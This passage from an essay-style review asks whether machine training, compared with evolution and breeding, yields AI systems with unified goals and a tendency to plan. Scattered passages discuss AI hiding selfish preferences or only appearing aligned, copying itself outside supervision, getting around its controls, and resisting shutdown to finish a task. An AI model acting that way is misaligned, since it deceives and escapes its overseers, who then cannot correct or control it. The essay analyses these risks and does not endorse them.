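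Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences did predict which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. So a stated preference may affect decisions that resemble the question used to elicit it without motivating the model more generally. Neither finding shows whether preferences and behavior are more closely linked in larger models.

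A model can also rank items consistently and still give inconsistent estimates of how much better one is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge how much a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a jacket and $20 for a hat, it should also estimate that the person would want $10 to swap the jacket for the hat. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences rather than stating their own, so this doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues.

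Details unrelated to the outcomes can also affect a choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a clear difference between how coherent models are about the economic content of a choice and how little they are affected by features with no economic importance. For example, a model might have sensible attitudes to risk but still be more likely to choose an investment if it is listed first. Averaging over both orders would hide this effect and make the resulting utility function look more coherent than the model's actual choices.

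### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers measure goal-directedness itself. MacDermott and colleagues imagine a mouse in a maze and ask how well one can predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to reach some cheese. The mouse gets the lowest score if it moves at random and the highest if there is always a single best move and the mouse makes it.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that any such score is objective. Suppose a black hole replaces the cheese and will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. Moving randomly would then work as well as any other way of reaching the black hole, so the mouse's moves can't reveal whether it wants to get there. MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by proving that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. But Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse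 affects the result depends on how the researcher describes the situation.

They also argue that a goal can always be specified more finely. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals could produce the same path through the maze. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing, and the other mouse's best response depends on which. Working out the best strategies for both quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

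Researchers who look inside the system still have to choose how to describe it. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to distinguish the activations of networks that had learned from sparse feedback from those of networks that had learned from frequent feedback, and treated sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a method still needs a way to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it.

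A score does depend on which goal the researcher has in mind. But an experimenter can answer some of the questions about the mouse. If the mouse has just eaten its fill of cheese and now heads for a piece of apple, it wasn't simply after any food to stop its hunger. Outcome devaluation works the same way, and it doesn't require a complete list of everything the animal might want.

Comparing models of different ability is harder. A mouse with a better sense of direction will reach the cheese by a shorter route and score higher, even if it wants the cheese no more than a clumsier mouse does. Everitt and colleagues try to correct for this by first measuring an agent's abilities, then comparing its behavior with the best that any agent with those abilities could achieve. If a mouse can smell cheese from only two squares away, they would compare it with an ideal mouse that has the same weak nose.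 Without this kind of correction, goal-directedness would seem to rise with capability even if only capability had changed.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behavior with probes of a model's activations. The researchers first check what the agent can do, then alter its environment and give it tasks with more than one goal. Repeating this evaluation on increasingly capable models, and adding conflicts between goals from unrelated tasks, would come closer to testing whether capable models act on a single set of goals.

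## Which differences between evolution and machine training change the answer?

AI systems are more likely than animals to plan. They can spend longer working out what to do, they learn from text written by people who plan, and their developers earn more from systems that finish long tasks. The differences between evolution and training give much less reason to expect that an AI will pursue a single set of goals than that it will plan. Some of these differences remove causes of inner conflict in animals, but others remove things that force an animal to behave consistently.

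### A small genome and a large network

Natural selection changes a genome, which builds a brain that then learns for itself. Steven Byrnes writes in an answer to *Natural selection vs gradient descent* that evolution is mostly designing a learning algorithm that runs within a lifetime. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the numbers that the trained system uses.

A genome is far too small to specify the strength of every connection between nerve cells in a brain. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases of four kinds, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion of these connections (synapses), or about 17,000 for every bit. Genes can specify drives such as hunger, and rules for learning. By contrast, training adjusted all 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. At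 two bytes each, those parameters take up about 1,000 times as much space as the genome.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares think the genome's limited size helps explain why people can be sincerely friendly. Someone who really cares about their friends will look like a good friend, and the genes that build such a person take up much less space than a complete guide to faking friendship, which would not fit. Gradient descent can give a model huge numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it may not produce the same sincere friendliness. Their "wild guess" was that Llama is an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns with some deeper structures, though they found it harder to call the models of 2025 shallow.

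By itself, this difference makes planning slightly less likely in AI, because a network with ample storage capacity is under less pressure to replace memorized moves with a model of its environment. The effect may be small, since a brain also has ample capacity once it starts learning. The difference matters more for how unified a system's goals are. An animal inherits a fairly short list of drives, while training could leave a network with many separate tendencies.

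But training also removes one possible source of conflict found in evolution, where a change that helps one gene spread can harm other genes in the same body. A network's parameters don't spread separately, and gradient descent adjusts them all at each step to improve the same score.

Training also provides far more feedback than evolution. Robson's animals needed inherited preferences partly because they had too few offspring to learn from, whereas a network can receive scores on millions of short tasks. But no developer can run millions of year-long projects, so training for them has to reward shorter tasks or early signs of progress, and a model may learn to pursue those signs instead of the project's success.

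### Does the criterion stay the same?

The traits that natural selection favors can reverse. Most peppered moths in England were pale until factory soot darkened the places where they rested. Birds then found the pale moths more easily, so dark moths became common, and pale ones became common again when pollution fell. A developer who trains a network to classify pictures rewards the same thing throughout training. If the analogy with evolution holds at all, we might expect an AI to match what its training rewarded more closely than an animal matches what selection favored.

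Robson's model supports part of this. When a system is trained on thousands of different software problems and rewarded whenever its program passes the tests, the desired result stays the same while the way to get it changes. This kind of training should therefore favor systems that respond to expected results.

The training objective changes more for language models than for picture classifiers. Developers usually train language models to predict text, then to give answers people like, then to complete tasks that software can check. Each stage can leave tendencies that the next doesn't remove. Even a reward that never changes needn't produce a single goal if each task has its own score.

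### Time to think and no single body

Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution left the human brain with severe limits on speed, memory and computing power. An animal facing a predator may have less than a second to act, while a language model can often spend minutes or hours on a problem. The model can also write down intermediate results, which Hubinger and colleagues listed among the conditions that favor search.

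Writing helps a network reason because its computation for each token has a fixed depth. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama 3.1 405B can perform only about 500 operations in sequence before it produces a token. A model that reasons in writing can perform far more by reading what it has already written. Computation still costs money, and customers dislike waiting, so there is some pressure to answer simple requests by rule. Still, this difference makes planning much more likely in AI than in animals.

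It may also make unity less likely. An animal has one body, but some copies of an AI model can write software for one customer while others book travel for someone else, and no physical constraint forces the copies to rank their priorities the same way.

### Learning from people who already have goals

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people explain what they want and how they intend to get it, while no animal is born with a record of other creatures' plans. Gwern writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that he thought the danger of hidden planning in passive systems was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could imitate agents.

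Human text also gives a network concepts that a genome can't hold. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 can define inclusive genetic fitness, a concept that took people thousands of years to develop. Dog breeders can't write the idea of an ideal companion into a dog's genes, so they select for traits that correlate with it, such as lower levels of stress hormones. Developers training a language model can at least try to connect its behavior to the concept itself.

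A model can learn a concept from human text without adopting it as a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the model to someone who learns to predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Training on human text therefore makes it easier to build a system that plans, but leaves open which goals it will plan for.

Machine training may leave a system with many goals. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that much apparent deception in language models comes from continuing a story. A model in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say, and the same model in a romance novel declares its love. If he is right, the context determines which goals appear. Developers work against this by training models to keep to one character, sometimes with a document that sets out its values. A consistent character is not the same as a single goal, but this training is more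 direct than anything natural selection has done to unify an animal's motives.

### Agents against tools

Gradient descent is currently the main selection pressure on AI, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), but developers and users also discard systems that disappoint them after release. What people buy therefore influences what developers train. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies try to make their systems act more independently because users want this and it makes business sense.

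Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once hoped that powerful AI would work more like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

Gwern argues that agents will beat tools, partly because people are slow. If a person's checks take half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

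Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think. An agent can do anything a tool does by not acting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it learns when acting doesn't help.

The argument about speed is convincing, but the argument about intelligence uses the word "agent" too broadly. Some of Gwern's examples are attention mechanisms, which determine which parts of an input a network gives the most weight. These can make a network much better at translation even if the network never predicts the effects of its actions in the world. Choosing experiments is closer to planning, but it requires a goal only for the length of the investigation.

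Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative to general agents in 2019. He expects general competence to come from many AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might propose designs for a bridge, another test them and a third estimate the price, while people decide which bridge to build. Other services could develop new ones as needed. Together they could do anything a general agent could, and none would need a goal that lasted beyond its task.

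Drexler doesn't deny that people will build agents, and according to a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he assumes that concerns about them are important. The post argues that anyone who can assemble a well-behaved general system, whether or not from tools, could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent. This is a good objection to relying on AI services for safety, but it doesn't refute Drexler's claim that a system can be competent without having a lasting goal.

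The AI products of 2026 support part of each view. Companies sell agents that write, run and debug programs, and they train these agents with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results software can check. As Gwern expected, customers evidently want the work done, not only advice. But most jobs are still bounded in Drexler's sense, because a customer sets the task and pays for the computation, and the next job may have an unrelated aim.

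Those bounds protect people less as jobs get longer. An agent that works for 16 hours makes many decisions that nobody reviews, and customers would rather not review them, for the reasons of speed that Gwern describes. Commercial selection therefore strongly favors planning and persistence. It favors a lasting goal only if that goal helps with customers' tasks or does no harm that customers notice.

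### The dispute over the evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to human evolution to argue that a system may not want what its training rewarded. Selection favored people who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects this comparison and a related one about sudden gains in ability. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outrun the methods that kept it safe.)

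Pope argues that humans progressed rapidly because culture began to preserve what they learned. Without culture, what an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Even if culture preserved only a ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers don't discard learning on that scale, so Pope sees no similar speedup available to AI from preserving more of it.

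He also denies that contraception shows what happens when a trained system is put in a new environment. Modern people's brains learned from modern experience from the start, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one system trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to this one.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that it is hardly reassuring if people's goals depend on the details of their upbringing, because an AI's goals may then depend on the details of its training, which companies keep changing. It also argues that evolution must provide some evidence about AI. If civilization had developed slowly over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, we should be more optimistic about AI. The opposite history should therefore count at least a little against optimism.

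Pope seems right that people who grow up in different environments are like separate training runs, and this changes what the human cases are evidence for. A child who grows up on a kibbutz with an inherited mechanism for avoiding incest is like a new model trained with the same reward rule on different data. The maze network that headed for the corner instead of the cheese had already been trained when it entered a new environment, so it is better evidence about that situation than any human example.

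Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* instead compares gradient descent to evolution, and what a model picks up from its prompt to human learning. Each conversation then corresponds to a new lifetime, which somewhat weakens Pope's objection. Neither comparison is exact, because gradient descent does jobs that evolution divides between genomes and brains.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* treats humans as an example of successful alignment, because our intelligence greatly increased our reproductive success. If intelligent species often stopped pursuing what selection favored, we might expect to find the remains of civilizations built by earlier species, such as dinosaurs. But one successful species is a very small sample, and a species can have high fitness without wanting it, as plankton do when they respond to light.

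### Breeding instead of natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development already meets the conditions for natural selection, because AI systems vary, some survive and spread better than others, and later systems inherit features from successful ones. He expects this to produce selfish AI, since natural selection usually produces selfish organisms.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions and has produced many meek, obedient animals. They think the important question is who controls reproduction. A dog that attacks people may never breed, and a model that customers or regulators dislike may have no successors. Competition can also reward safety. Airlines became safer while competing for passengers, because passengers and regulators demanded it. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could be very dangerous if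 they went "feral" by copying themselves without supervision. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people breed some dogs to fight.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but they find the comparison with livestock less comforting. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they object that people have bred animals for traits with little effect on control, such as coat color, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which is what lets humans control other species. They add that once a model's parameters are public, many people can copy and modify it, and may select for very different traits.

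Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, as it was with medieval crops. He also notes that chess programs have become vastly better at chess without becoming harder to control. But the chess example is weak evidence about an agent trained to get around unexpected obstacles in software and on the internet, because such an agent has much more opportunity to get around its controls.

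As Darwin noticed, breeders can select only on "external and visible characters". *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who control which AI systems replicate. Strong enough control can make alignment an advantage even when it would otherwise be a disadvantage, but an AI might only appear aligned, or replicate through channels people don't control. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would need selfish motives before it had any reason to hide them. But training, as well as natural selection, could leave an AI with preferences it has reason to hide.

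Domestication is a better comparison than natural selection when people control which systems are copied. It suggests that AI will be goal-directed in the ways buyers find useful. A good sheepdog works for hours and still stops when the shepherd whistles, so breeding can combine persistence with obedience, at least in an animal that can't outwit the shepherd. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* is more hopeful about AI because gradient descent can correct each parameter, while a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear. But gradient descent can correct only behavior that affects the score.

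### Which animal findings carry over

Findings that depend on the structure of a task carry over best from evolution to machine training. Planning helped simulated prey when simple rules failed because of obstacles, and it helps a network in Sokoban for much the same reason. Choices are likely to be most consistent where a system often makes the same trade-off and loses something by making it badly, whether the system is a monkey choosing juice or a model choosing between speed and accuracy.

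Trained networks, like evolved organisms, can end up with goals that differ from the criterion they were selected on. The problem is less severe in machine training because a network can represent what its developers want, and they can keep training it when they see a mistake. But if two goals earn the same reward throughout training, that reward doesn't steer gradient descent toward the intended one, just as natural selection doesn't favor either of two goals that lead to equal reproductive success.

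The experiments on habits apply only partly to machine learning. Like the overtrained mice, Leela doesn't always act on what it can predict. But the mice became habitual while they were still learning from steady rewards. Most language models keep the same parameters after release, so a week of repetitive work wouldn't make them more habitual. No one has shown that longer training would do so either.

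The model of shared risk may apply even better to AI than to animals, because copies of an AI model are more alike than the members of any animal family. Explanations of inconsistency that depend on brains being slow and using a lot of energy apply less well to AI, and neural networks have no equivalent of the conflict between maternal and paternal genes.

We also shouldn't expect AI to fear death the way animals do. Animals that failed to avoid danger left fewer descendants, but gradient descent keeps updating a network whether or not it tries to protect itself. An AI could still learn self-protection from human text, or resist being switched off because it predicts that a shutdown would stop it from finishing a task.
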